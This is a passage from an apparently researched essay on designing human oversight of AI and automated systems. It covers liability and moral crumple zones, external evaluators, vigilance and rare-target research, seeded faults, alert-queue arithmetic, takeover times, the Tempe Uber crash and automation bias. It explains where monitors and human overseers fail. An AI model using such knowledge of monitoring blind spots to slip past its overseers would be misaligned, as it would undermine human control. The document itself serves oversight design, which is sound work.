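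Madeleine Clare Elish, one of the two researchers behind the term "liability sponge", also calls the person in that position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a human operator who had little control over the technology can absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the technology's reputation. The operators at Three Mile Island are one of her examples. Blaming the operator also makes another accident more likely, because it gives the organisation less reason to repair the system.

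Goldenfein goes further in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* and claims that studies consistently show no improvement in system performance from human oversight. The studies covered so far are more mixed. The Moscow radiologists missed fewer bleeds than the AI tools alone, but the human-AI combinations that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone. These results support Green's demand for evidence about each arrangement, but they do not show that oversight always fails.

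Goldenfein argues that laws put overseers in different positions. A "final decision-maker" and a "system operator" have different powers and different relationships with the organisation that controls the system. Article 22 seems closest to the first position, and Article 14 to the second. Evidence that people make poor final decision-makers would therefore not prove that they cannot operate a stop button.

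### When the requirements cannot be met

The best reply to Green and Elish is to make every mandatory allocation conditional. A designer may give a function to a person only if that person will have what the function requires, including the four conditions of effective oversight described earlier. The organisation should have to show this before it uses the system. Green similarly proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review.

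An agency could use this condition as an excuse to remove people. It might give a caseworker two minutes per flag, find that she misses most errors, and conclude that the software should decide alone. But if claimants are owed human consideration, the agency's process is at fault for the errors she misses, and the agency has to give her more time or stop charging people on the basis of flags. If she was only an independent check on errors, the agency may replace her with another check, including an automated one that performs better in tests.

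Suppose a caseworker needs the employer's original wage report to check each of the software's flags independently, and the report is missing for 40 of the 300 claims flagged each week. She has no independent evidence for those 40, so her approval would only be a formality. The agency could obtain the reports or limit the software to the other 260 claims. If it can do neither, it should not issue the 40 charges.

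Sometimes events move too fast for people to perform a function, however many staff are available. A designer can then have people make the decision earlier. In a high-speed market, for example, nobody can review each order before it goes out, but people can set a maximum loss in advance, and software can halt trading when losses reach it. People still decide how much risk is acceptable, but this works only if they understand what the limit will and will not prevent, and if the automatic halt is reliable.

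Part 53 applies this principle strictly. An applicant who does not want to rely on operators must prove that the plant is safe without them, so unreliable operators do not justify a weaker safety case. Similarly, it would be useful to ask an organisation that uses AI whether its safety case relies on a person catching errors and, if so, what evidence it has that she will. The comparison is limited because reactor designers can rely on well-understood physics, while AI developers usually have nothing comparable. For many AI systems, neither the automation nor the overseer will be dependable enough to support the safety case alone. The remaining options are to restrict what the system can do or not to use it.

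Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively, even if it performs well alone. The provider therefore cannot choose the self-reliant option, and appointing an overseer in name does not meet the requirement if people cannot oversee the system effectively.

### Oversight from outside the operating team

An overseer inside the team that builds or runs a system may have the necessary knowledge but still be under pressure to keep the system running. Gaube and colleagues allow for oversight distributed across several organisations. Two arrangements from 2026 move part of the oversight work outside the operating team.

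One arrangement is the embedded evaluator, an assessor from another organisation who works inside an AI company. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for such evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic committed to having them. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match the commitment. The other is the independent audit, which Illinois's SB 315 provides for.

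An embedded evaluator can observe decisions while the company is still making them and may notice a problem before a system is released, but working closely with the company's staff could make her less independent over time. An auditor keeps more distance but usually examines evidence after the event, so an audit is better for checking whether a company followed its own procedures than for stopping a harmful action in progress. In both cases, software can collect the logs and search them for unusual events. The evaluator and auditor should choose some of the samples themselves, because a company that selects all the evidence can hide its failures.

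Independence does not give either of them the power to intervene. If an evaluator finds a system unsafe but can tell only the company's managers, she has monitored it, but the people whose judgement she was brought in to check still decide whether to stop it. Her role statement therefore needs to specify whom she can inform outside the company, whether she can delay a release, and who pays her. The company can also withdraw a voluntary pledge, possibly when the evaluator's findings become expensive. A legal duty is harder to escape, but it still depends on a regulator or court that will act on her reports.

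## Monitoring: where people fail and what to automate

After leaving a function to a person, the designer has to find where people tend to fail at it and choose an aid for each weakness. Psychologists have closely studied three weaknesses in monitoring: people notice less the longer they watch, miss things that rarely happen, and stop checking a machine that usually works. Aids exist for all three, but each creates a problem that the designer has to plan for.

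### Hits, misses and false alarms

In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues suggest judging oversight partly by whether overseers detect and override wrong AI outputs. Signal detection theory offers a way to measure this. Stopping a harmful output is a hit, and letting it through is a miss. Stopping a harmless output is a false alarm, and letting it through is a correct rejection.

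The theory separates two reasons for a poor result. Sensitivity is how well the overseer can tell harmful outputs from harmless ones. Her criterion is how much evidence she wants before she calls an output harmful. Psychologists write sensitivity as d′ and calculate it as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A rate of 50% is in the middle, so its z is 0. Rates of 84%, 16% and 2.3% give about 1, −1 and −2.

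Suppose a caseworker begins her shift well and later misses half of the wrong fraud flags. Her results could have changed in either of two ways:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the shift | 84% | 16% | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| Later, with a stricter criterion | 50% | 2.3% | 0 − (−2) = 2 |
| Later, with lower sensitivity | 50% | 16% | 0 − (−1) = 1 |

The detection rate is the same in both later rows, so Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, warn against relying on it alone. With a stricter criterion, the caseworker can still tell good flags from bad but hesitates to cancel one, perhaps because her manager questions every cancellation, which the agency can change. If her sensitivity has dropped, she is less able to tell them apart and needs a rest or better evidence.

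### Watching for too long

Norman Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, is the classic demonstration of the first weakness. Volunteers watched a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% within half an hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. The vigilance decrement is this tendency to detect fewer rare signals the longer a person keeps watching.

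Mackworth also found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decrement, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*).

Researchers still disagree about what changes during a long watch. Most experiments in the 1960s and 1970s suggested that people adopt a stricter criterion, meaning they need stronger evidence before they report a signal. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues of 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies found that people also lose sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from other events. The average drop was 0.71 standard deviations.

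The pace of events changed the average effect, but the direction depended on the task. When people had to compare each sound or light with one they remembered, the effect was 0.38 at a slow pace and 0.72 at a fast one. When each event contained everything they needed for the comparison, it was 0.91 at a slow pace and 0.74 at a fast one. Slowing events down therefore does not reliably reduce the effect, although the 0.91 comes from only seven conditions.

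Klein and Feltmate report that newer research disputes the loss of sensitivity. Sensitivity (d′) is hard to estimate because people in these experiments raise very few false alarms. Also, someone who looks away or daydreams produces neither hits nor false alarms, which can look like both a stricter criterion and lower sensitivity in the data. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, also treat the decrement as one of the most robust findings in psychology and its cause as unsettled. They point to experiments in which performance declined less in more motivated people.

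A designer can shorten the watch without settling that dispute. The decrement typically appears within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*. Overseers who rotate between tasks at fixed intervals therefore have to swap often, and half an hour is a more sensible limit than two hours. Brief pauses may also help. In an early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline.

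Handovers create a new problem, because an overseer who has just sat down doesn't know that her colleague saw two odd payments to the same account 20 minutes ago. If the two of them spend five minutes of every half hour on a briefing, they lose a sixth of the watch. Software can shorten the briefing by keeping a list of open concerns for the next person.

Feedback also helps. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports an 18-minute experiment in which sensitivity fell by 1.09 standardised units among people without feedback and by 0.40 among people who periodically learned how they were doing. But the experimenters could give this feedback because they knew the right answers. An organisation usually can't tell an overseer how many harmful outputs she has just missed, because it would have stopped the ones it knew about.

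Changing what the overseer watches also helps. After reviewing the early experiments, the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded that people's detection does not decline when the signals stay in view. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* similarly distinguishes vigilance experiments, in which signals are brief, from medical screening, in which the image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. Software that records events and queues them makes live monitoring more like screening. The overseer can then look away for a minute without missing anything, provided the action can wait for her.

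The most thorough remedy is to automate the monitoring itself. An automatic detector compares every event with a rule or a learned pattern and alerts a person when something looks wrong, as the ground proximity warning does for pilots in Wiener and Curry's account. *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* (Roscoe, 1997) describes the idea that machines should monitor people as once radical and now a cornerstone of system design. A detector works as well in the second hour as in the first. But a person has to examine its alerts, and when harm is rare, most of them will be false.

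### Missing what is rare

People are bad at finding rare things even when they aren't tired and the evidence stays in view. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered, noisy pictures and varied how many of the pictures contained one.

| Pictures that contained a tool | Tools that the volunteers missed |
|---|---|
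| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

This is the prevalence effect, and training does not remove it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport screeners.

How often each type of target appears also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports data from a game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rare items may have been harder to see. Still, an overseer who is good at catching common harmful actions could often miss those that occur about once a year.

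One explanation is that people who rarely find anything give up each search sooner. Making them search longer has mostly failed as a remedy. Becker and colleagues list experiments in which researchers delayed people's answers, showed them half of the picture at a time, or used an eye tracker to point out the areas they hadn't looked at. None of these got rid of the effect. Having two people search has had mixed results.

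In another attempt, researchers eliminated the prevalence effect by asking people which item in a picture most resembled the target. The effect came back when other researchers added a second step, in which people had to decide whether that item was a target. This should worry anyone who designs alerts, because an automatic detector performs the first step and leaves the second to a person.

Some misses are slips. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people can get so used to answering "nothing there" that they respond before they have finished looking. People could catch these mistakes when experimenters let them correct their last answer. An "undo" button that works for a minute after each decision is a simple aid, but it doesn't help when the person never saw the target.

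Sorting cases by risk addresses the cause more directly because it makes real targets common in part of the queue. The breast-screening trial described earlier sorted cases by risk score. The trial's detection rate and earlier studies of the tool suggest that 5% to 6% of the women in the highest-scoring tenth had a detectable cancer, compared with fewer than 0.1% of the rest.

A radiologist reading the top tenth therefore had much better odds of finding a target than one reading a random pile. But sorting makes targets even rarer in the other nine-tenths, and a low score gives her a reason to look less carefully. The trial kept one reader for those examinations. A designer who sorts cases also has to decide how much human reading the low-risk pile gets, since targets that the tool scores too low end up there.

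### Seeded faults

The designer can also make targets more common by adding seeded faults, which are known errors placed among real cases. Airports in many countries already do this with software that inserts a fake weapon into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports the weapon, the software immediately identifies it as fake. Airports do this mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance, but the extra targets may also help screeners find real weapons.

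Becker and colleagues tested this with students who looked for a letter T among Ls. The students got no feedback on the real displays, one in ten of which contained a T. In one version, the researchers mixed 50 extra displays into the 250 real ones. Every extra display contained a T, which the software circled after the student answered. Students found more of the Ts in the real displays with the extra ones than without them, and they raised hardly any more false alarms.

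In a later experiment, students searched for two letters, and the seeded displays raised their detection of real targets from 68.0% to 75.6%, so they missed about a quarter fewer. Eye tracking suggested that they improved because they looked first at items that resembled the letter they had seen most often in the seeded displays. They didn't look at more items before giving up.

That guidance is also the main limitation. When every seeded display contained the same letter, the students became no better at finding the other one. An overseer whose seeded faults are all duplicate payments may become quicker to spot duplicate payments but no better at noticing that an AI system has sent out a customer's medical records. The designer therefore needs to seed varied faults, including rare and serious types, and add new types as the organisation learns of them, although this still leaves out types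 that nobody has thought of.

The evidence for seeded faults is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and other researchers tried seven ways of reducing misses. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. The study of breast-screening protocols found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having a second person screen the images. Seeded faults may still be useful, but an organisation that can afford a second reader should compare the two.

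Feedback may also affect which kind of error people make. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) contrasts the usual rise in misses when targets are rare with an opposite tendency to start counting doubtful cases as targets, and examines whether feedback explains the difference. Becker and colleagues concluded that the benefit they found came from making targets seem more common rather than from the feedback alone.

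Seeded faults also bring practical problems. Each takes as long to review as a real case. The software must remove each one before anyone acts on it, or someone could freeze a real customer's account over a fictitious fraud. The faults must also look genuine, because an overseer who can recognise them by an odd date or a familiar name will learn to find only seeded faults.

### Trusting automation that usually works

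Even a well-rested overseer can fail at monitoring when the automation gives her little reason to check it. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its actual failure rate warrants.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment in which 24 adults ran a simple flight simulation. They kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while automation monitored four gauges and corrected any that drifted out of range. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. When the automation failed to detect one, the participant had to notice it and press a key. The researchers told the participants that the automation was not completely reliable.

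For half of the participants, the automation's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for some of them and 9 of the 16 for the rest. For the other half, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. After the first block, the people with variable automation detected significantly more of its failures. Their detection rate exceeded 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for people with constant automation stayed low. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-automation group improved but still didn't catch up.

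The prevalence effect can't easily explain this. Within the constant group, some people had seven failures to find in each block and others had two, yet their detection rates did not differ significantly. Because the automation behaved the same way every time, people seem to have formed an early opinion of it and stopped testing that opinion.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, report two experiments with 40 participants, probably including these 24. The difference between automation of constant and variable reliability became substantial after about 20 minutes. But when people only had to watch the gauges, they detected failures very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability varied.

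Complacency in these experiments was therefore a problem of divided attention. A hospital creates the same problem when it asks a radiologist to monitor the tool while she reads scans, answers the telephone and supervises a trainee. Making monitoring a separate task should help, but a long session would expose her to the vigilance decrement. Together, the two sets of findings favour short periods in which she only monitors.

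To help keep people alert without making its automation less reliable, an organisation can vary the number of seeded faults from week to week and hide some of them among the cases that the automation has passed as safe. The overseer then has a reason to look at those cases too. The experiments varied real failures rather than seeded faults, so the organisation should check that this works.

Another aid is to return the task to manual control for short periods. An experiment in the 1992 report tested whether switching back and forth does any harm. Three groups of six people did three tasks by hand for ten minutes, then had one task automated for ten minutes, and then did all three by hand again. They went through this cycle four times. Automating one task generally improved performance on the others, though less so with practice. When people took the task back, they did it about as well as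 before, and as well as a fourth group that had never had automation.

The experiment had only six people in each group, so it could have missed a small negative effect, and it covered minutes rather than months. It also tested how well people resumed the task, not how well they monitored afterwards. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested monitoring in 1996 and found that people detected more automation failures after ten minutes of manual control.

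Returning a task to manual control creates a new risk, because the person may do it worse than the machine. The radiologist's 20 scans a week are a small return to manual control, and the hold on disputed reports limits the risk. When a task is too fast or too dangerous to hand back even briefly, an overseer can practise on recorded cases, where mistakes harm nobody.

### An alert queue

The aids interact, and a worked example shows how. Suppose a company's AI system takes 100,000 actions a week on customers' accounts, and 10 of them are harmful. At two minutes per action, people would need more than 3,300 hours to check them all. The company installs a detector that catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The number of alerts is

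10 × 0.9 + 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 9 + 1,000 = 1,009

Only 9 of the alerts, or 0.9%, are real. An overseer needs about 34 hours, most of her working week, to review all the alerts.

In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 30% of targets at 1% prevalence. A detector that catches 90% of harmful actions would flag 9 out of 10. If the person checking its alerts also missed 30%, she would miss 2.7 of those 9 on average and stop 6.3. Including the one the detector missed, 3.7 of the 10 would go ahead. A manager who knew only the detector's catch rate and that a person checks every alert would probably expect a better result.

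If the company adds 100 seeded faults, the queue grows to 1,109 alerts, of which 109 are real or seeded, so the apparent prevalence is 9.8%. At Wolfe's 16% miss rate for 10% prevalence, the reviewer would miss 1.4 of the 9 harmful actions and stop 7.6. She would stop about 1.3 more harmful actions a week than without the seeded faults, and reviewing would take her an extra 3 hours and 20 minutes.

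Seeding faults may also increase false alarms. If it makes her more suspicious, so that she wrongly stops 2% of the 1,000 harmless alerts instead of 1%, she will stop 10 more harmless actions each week. Seeding is then worthwhile only if a harmful action is at least eight times as bad as a wrongly stopped harmless one.

The company could instead make the detector stricter, so that it flags only 0.1% of harmless actions. Signal detection theory applies to detectors as well as people. This detector's sensitivity, d′, is z(0.90) − z(0.01), or about 3.6. If that stays the same and the usual bell curves fit, its hit rate falls to about 70%. The queue then contains 7 harmful actions and 100 harmless ones, so 6.5% of the alerts are real.

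That prevalence lies between two of Wolfe's, and a miss rate of 20% is a reasonable guess. One overseer would stop 5.6 harmful actions, slightly fewer than before, but she would need less than 4 hours instead of 34. The company could use some of the saved time to have a second person review every alert. If that person caught only half of what the first missed, together they would stop 6.3.

| Arrangement | Alerts | Hours of review | Assumed miss rate | Harmful actions stopped, out of 10 |
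|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector, one overseer | 1,009 | 33.6 | 30% | 6.3 |
| The same with 100 seeded faults | 1,109 | 37.0 | 16% | 7.6 |
| Stricter detector, one overseer | 107 | 3.6 | 20% | 5.6 |
| Stricter detector, two overseers | 107 | 7.1 | 10% for the pair | 6.3 |

These miss rates are only illustrative. They come from volunteers looking for tools in pictures, whereas the overseer reads records, has two minutes for each alert and may know the customers' history. She could do much better than the volunteers, but she could also do worse, because a harmful action may look ordinary until she works out what it will lead to.

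The benefit of the seeded faults is especially uncertain. The calculation assumes that they resemble the 9 harmful actions and have the same effect as real faults. In their first experiment, Becker and colleagues raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%, not from 1% to 10%. If seeding instead cut the overseer's misses by a quarter, as in their eye-tracking experiment, she would stop 6.9 harmful actions a week rather than 7.6, and seeding would account for about 0.6 of them.

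The comparison between the two detector settings is probably more useful than any single figure. If a detector sends more alerts than the overseer can handle, some of what it catches will not be stopped. Engineers tend to judge a detector by how much it catches, but the company should choose the setting by measuring how much the detector and the overseer stop together.

### What to automate and what the person must still see

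The evidence favours automating the continuous part of monitoring. Machines should record events, compare each one with a standard, raise alerts and put the cases in order. People do this work badly because it is long and uneventful, and at 100,000 actions a week they can't do it at all. Machines can also time the overseer's breaks, pass open concerns to the next person and seed faults.

Deciding whether an alert is real is a better job for a person, as long as the queue is short enough for her to investigate each case. She needs the underlying records as well as the detector's score, like the caseworker who reviews fraud flags.

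She also has to see some of the cases the detector passed. Langer and colleagues note that people can monitor either every output or selected samples, and at this scale she can monitor only a sample. With the original detector, 98,991 actions a week raise no alert, and one of them is harmful. A random sample of 500 would include that action about once in 200 weeks, so random sampling is nearly useless for catching isolated harmful actions.

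Sampling passed actions is much better at revealing that the detector has a blind spot. Suppose a software update introduces a new kind of error that affects 1 in 200 passed actions and never triggers an alert. A sample of 500 would contain 2.5 of these errors on average. Even if the overseer failed to recognize 30% of the errors in her sample, she would have an 83% chance of finding at least one in the first week.

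If an overseer finds no harmful actions in a random sample of 500, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/500, or 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That would be almost 600 harmful actions a week. The limit is higher if the overseer misses harmful actions in the sample.

The company should therefore add a second, targeted sample of passed actions that can't be reversed, that scored just below the alert threshold, or that are of a type the detector has never flagged. The same review should include customer complaints, because they reach the company whether or not the detector flagged anything. At two minutes each, a random sample of 500 takes nearly 17 hours. With the original detector, the overseer has no time for that sample. With the stricter one, reviewing every alert twice and checking the random sample takes about 24 hours, which leaves 10 of the original 34 hours for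 the targeted sample and the complaints.

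## Intervention: where people fail and what to automate

People who monitor automation often can't take over when it fails, because automation takes away the practice and up-to-date knowledge they need to do so. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained this problem in industrial plants. Yet designers often make whoever monitors the automation responsible for intervening, assuming that a person can take over.

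An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots repeatedly. This skill fades without use, so an operator who has spent years watching automation may perform like a beginner. She will also find her instruments harder to interpret, because a swing in a reading could come from the fault or from her own correction. Since people usually take over after something has gone wrong, she needs more skill than usual.

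Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing before they intervene. Those who controlled a process by hand often came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn this. An operator who must respond within a minute of an alarm has to act without that knowledge. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it, as the reactor device did when it replaced leaking coolant, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

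Researchers call this loss of awareness and skill the out-of-the-loop problem. An organisation may not notice it for years, because the first people to oversee a new system are usually those who used to do the work themselves. Bainbridge warned that automated plants were relying on these people's skills, which the next generation could not be expected to have. Operators may therefore need the most training on the most reliable systems, because those are where they have the fewest chances to intervene.

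### The time test

A designer can check whether a person could intervene at all by adding up the time it takes to notice the alert, understand the situation, decide what to do and act. The total must be shorter than the time between the alert and irreversible harm.

For example, an alert might warn a company that its AI system, which acts on customers' accounts, is sending a customer's savings to an unfamiliar account. The company would have forty seconds before the money reached another bank and could no longer be recovered.

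| Step | Seconds needed | What could make it slower |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 10 | The overseer is working on another alert |
| Understanding | 60 | She has to find out what the customer asked for |
| Deciding | 15 | The system recommends letting the payment go |
| Acting | 5 | The cancel button takes time to have an effect |
| **Total** | **90** | |

The person monitoring the payment needs 90 seconds to intervene but has only 40. Telling her to hurry would not help, because noticing and understanding the problem alone take 70 seconds. Either an automatic hold on the payment must give her at least 50 more seconds, or the machine must reach a safe state itself, in which nothing gets worse while people work out what to do. Here it could cancel the payment and leave the money where it is.

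Fifty seconds is a minimum, because 90 seconds is only her average. If her times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 seconds, half of all alerts take her longer than that. To cover about 98% of them, she needs 150 seconds, so the hold must add 110. If she first has to spend a minute finishing another case, the hold must add 170.

Holding the payment until she decides avoids this guesswork. It also keeps the payment at level 5 of the automation scale described earlier, whereas a delay that expires puts it at level 6.

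The designer can also create time by raising the alert earlier, for example when the system drafts the payment rather than when it sends it. Bainbridge's advice for industrial plants similarly depends on how much time a failure allows:

| Situation | Who should respond |
|---|---|
| Shutting down is simple and cheap | The machine shuts down automatically |
| The process can safely run for several minutes | A person works out what is happening and shuts it down by hand |
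| There is less time, but enough for a rehearsed response | A person who practises often on a realistic simulator; the machine takes some of the actions if there are too many |
| The failure develops within seconds and without warning | The machine, however much a reliable automatic response costs |

Bainbridge concluded that the plant should not be built if nobody can make the automatic response in the last row reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

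### How quickly drivers take over

Many studies have measured how quickly drivers take over from automated driving. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. They defined takeover time as the time from a warning or a critical event on the road to the driver's first intervention, such as braking or steering. The average across 520 results was 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

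The researchers also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which gives better evidence of what causes the differences.

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the limit, compared with less | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Holding a device, compared with not holding one | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second shorter |
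| A request to take over, compared with no request | 0.58 seconds shorter |
| A sound, compared with only a visual signal (few studies) | 1.41 seconds shorter |

Drivers took over more slowly when they had more time to do so. They may have used the extra time to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, so a slow takeover can be a careful one. In some studies, drivers with little time took over quickly but braked or steered dangerously. Zhang and colleagues therefore doubt that designers should aim for a short average takeover time. They recommend giving drivers enough time, for instance by using sensors with a longer range.

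These figures are best treated as a lower limit for the time test. A driver who touches the brake after 2.72 seconds has begun to act but may not yet understand what is happening. Drivers can also see the hazard through the windscreen, whereas the overseer of the payment system must look for it in a customer's records. The benefits of practice, free hands and an audible alert are more likely to apply to her work than the times themselves.

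Even for driving, the averages can make takeovers look safer than they are. Almost all the experiments used simulators, where a slow response hurts nobody. The averages also left out drivers who never responded, who would be the most likely to crash. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against using their results to decide how much time is safe.

### The crash in Tempe

One night in March 2018, an automated test vehicle of Uber's killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the collision in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

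| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detected the pedestrian, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and lost track of her earlier movement with each change |
| 1.2 | The software predicted a collision but suppressed braking for one second, without alerting the operator |
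| About 1 | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 | The software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. Stopping from its earlier speed of 44 mph would have taken 2.1 seconds of full braking. An alert 0.2 seconds before impact was therefore useless, and an alert 1.2 seconds before would have come too late for the operator to stop the car. The design worked only if she noticed the danger without the software's help.

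The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding, and concluded that this would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. That is not much time, since drivers assigned to keep watching the road took 2.14 seconds on average to take over in the experiments Zhang and colleagues reviewed.

This operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB gave her distraction as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, rarely checking on its operators, and doing too little about complacency, which a designer would have expected from the monitoring studies described earlier.

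Uber had made one person responsible for both monitoring and emergency action, so a single lapse disabled both. About five months before the crash, it had also cut the operators in each car from two to one. The remaining operator had to watch the road and record unusual events on a tablet. She was at fault for watching a show, but blaming her alone for the crash would make her what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

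The car already had a Volvo automatic emergency braking system that could have responded faster. Uber disabled it while its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its system braked 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, avoided a collision in 17 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was evaluating its own system and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but independent track tests also showed that the system could avoid a similar collision or greatly reduce the car's speed.

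An automatic hold can stop a payment while a person thinks. Uber's one-second suppression was similar, but it paused the wrong action, holding back the brakes while the car kept moving. Uber did this because false alarms could have made the car brake violently for no reason. A designer worried about false alarms still has to ask which action would do harm during the pause. After the crash, Uber removed the suppression and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

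### Skill loss in endoscopists

Bainbridge's warning about fading skills now has some support from medicine. As mentioned earlier, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors examining the bowel with a camera detected precancerous growths less often without AI than they had before their clinics adopted it. The study's design matters because people often cite the result as proof that AI makes doctors worse.

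*AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds* (Ynetnews) describes a study of 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, they found growths in 226 of 795 patients before the centres introduced it and in 145 of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical publisher. The odds of finding a growth were still lower after exposure to AI in an analysis that also included patients' age and sex.

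Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the fall, but, as in any before-and-after comparison, something other than AI may have caused part of it. Ynetnews also reports that, after the centres adopted AI, whether an examination used it was random. That would keep doctors from reserving the AI for difficult patients, but the patients examined before and after its introduction could still differ. All the examinations took place within about seven months, so the study cannot show what happens over years.

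The researchers told GI & Hepatology News, in an article on The Hospitalist's website, that the fall appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, and pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". That change need not be a loss of skill, because doctors who are used to software marking suspicious areas may look less carefully when it is off, even if they can recognise a growth as well as ever. A reminder or a different search routine might quickly correct less careful searching, whereas lost skill would take practice to rebuild. Researchers could tell the two apart by testing whether the doctors still recognise growths in recorded images with the suspicious areas already in view.

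The result is also limited because the doctors were experienced. According to a media release on Scimex, it may not apply to all endoscopists, and studies of less experienced staff are needed. Trainees could be worse off, because they might never acquire the skill. The study justifies regularly measuring the unaided performance of people an organisation relies on to take over, but it doesn't show how much decline to expect.

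### Deciding whether to overrule the machine

An overseer with the time and skill to intervene must still decide whether the machine is wrong. Automation bias, which means following an automated recommendation instead of checking the evidence oneself, can lead to two kinds of error in that decision. The overseer may take no action because the system raised no alarm, or take a wrong action because the system recommended it.

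*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, describes flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made both mistakes. They erred about 55% of the time in scenarios where they could have checked the information they needed. The figure does not measure how often pilots make such mistakes on ordinary flights, but it does show that people may not use evidence even when they have access to it.

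People also err by trusting the machine too little. The Moscow radiologists missed 12 bleeds that the AI tools had correctly flagged. Bainbridge cites a study in which people left most of the work to a computer when they had little to do, but overrode it much more often when they were busy. In another study she cites, a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

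A rule that encourages people to override more often would therefore replace some errors with others. The aid proposed earlier for the hospital is better. The software hides the tool's answer until the radiologist has recorded her own. This takes time, so it is practical only if the action can wait. In the payment example, the overseer could not form an independent view in 40 seconds, but she could if the payment were held.

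### How far to automate

Automating the decision as well, to avoid these weaknesses, involves a trade-off. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined earlier experiments and found that more automation tended to improve performance while it worked, but people did worse when it failed. The danger was greatest once the automation went beyond gathering and analysing information to selecting decisions. This fits Bainbridge's account, because people who no longer make the decisions lose practice and awareness of the situation.

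Jamieson and Skraaning did not find this trade-off in realistic nuclear control-room work. If their result holds more widely, designers may be giving up useful automation to avoid a problem found mainly in laboratories.

Several differences between the settings could explain the disagreement. Laboratory volunteers usually learn a task shortly before the experiment, while nuclear operators have years of training to draw on when automation fails, even if they have not been following every step. A person in a simple experiment may also depend on a single aid, while control rooms have crews, alarms, written procedures and separate instruments, so a colleague may notice a failure that one operator misses.

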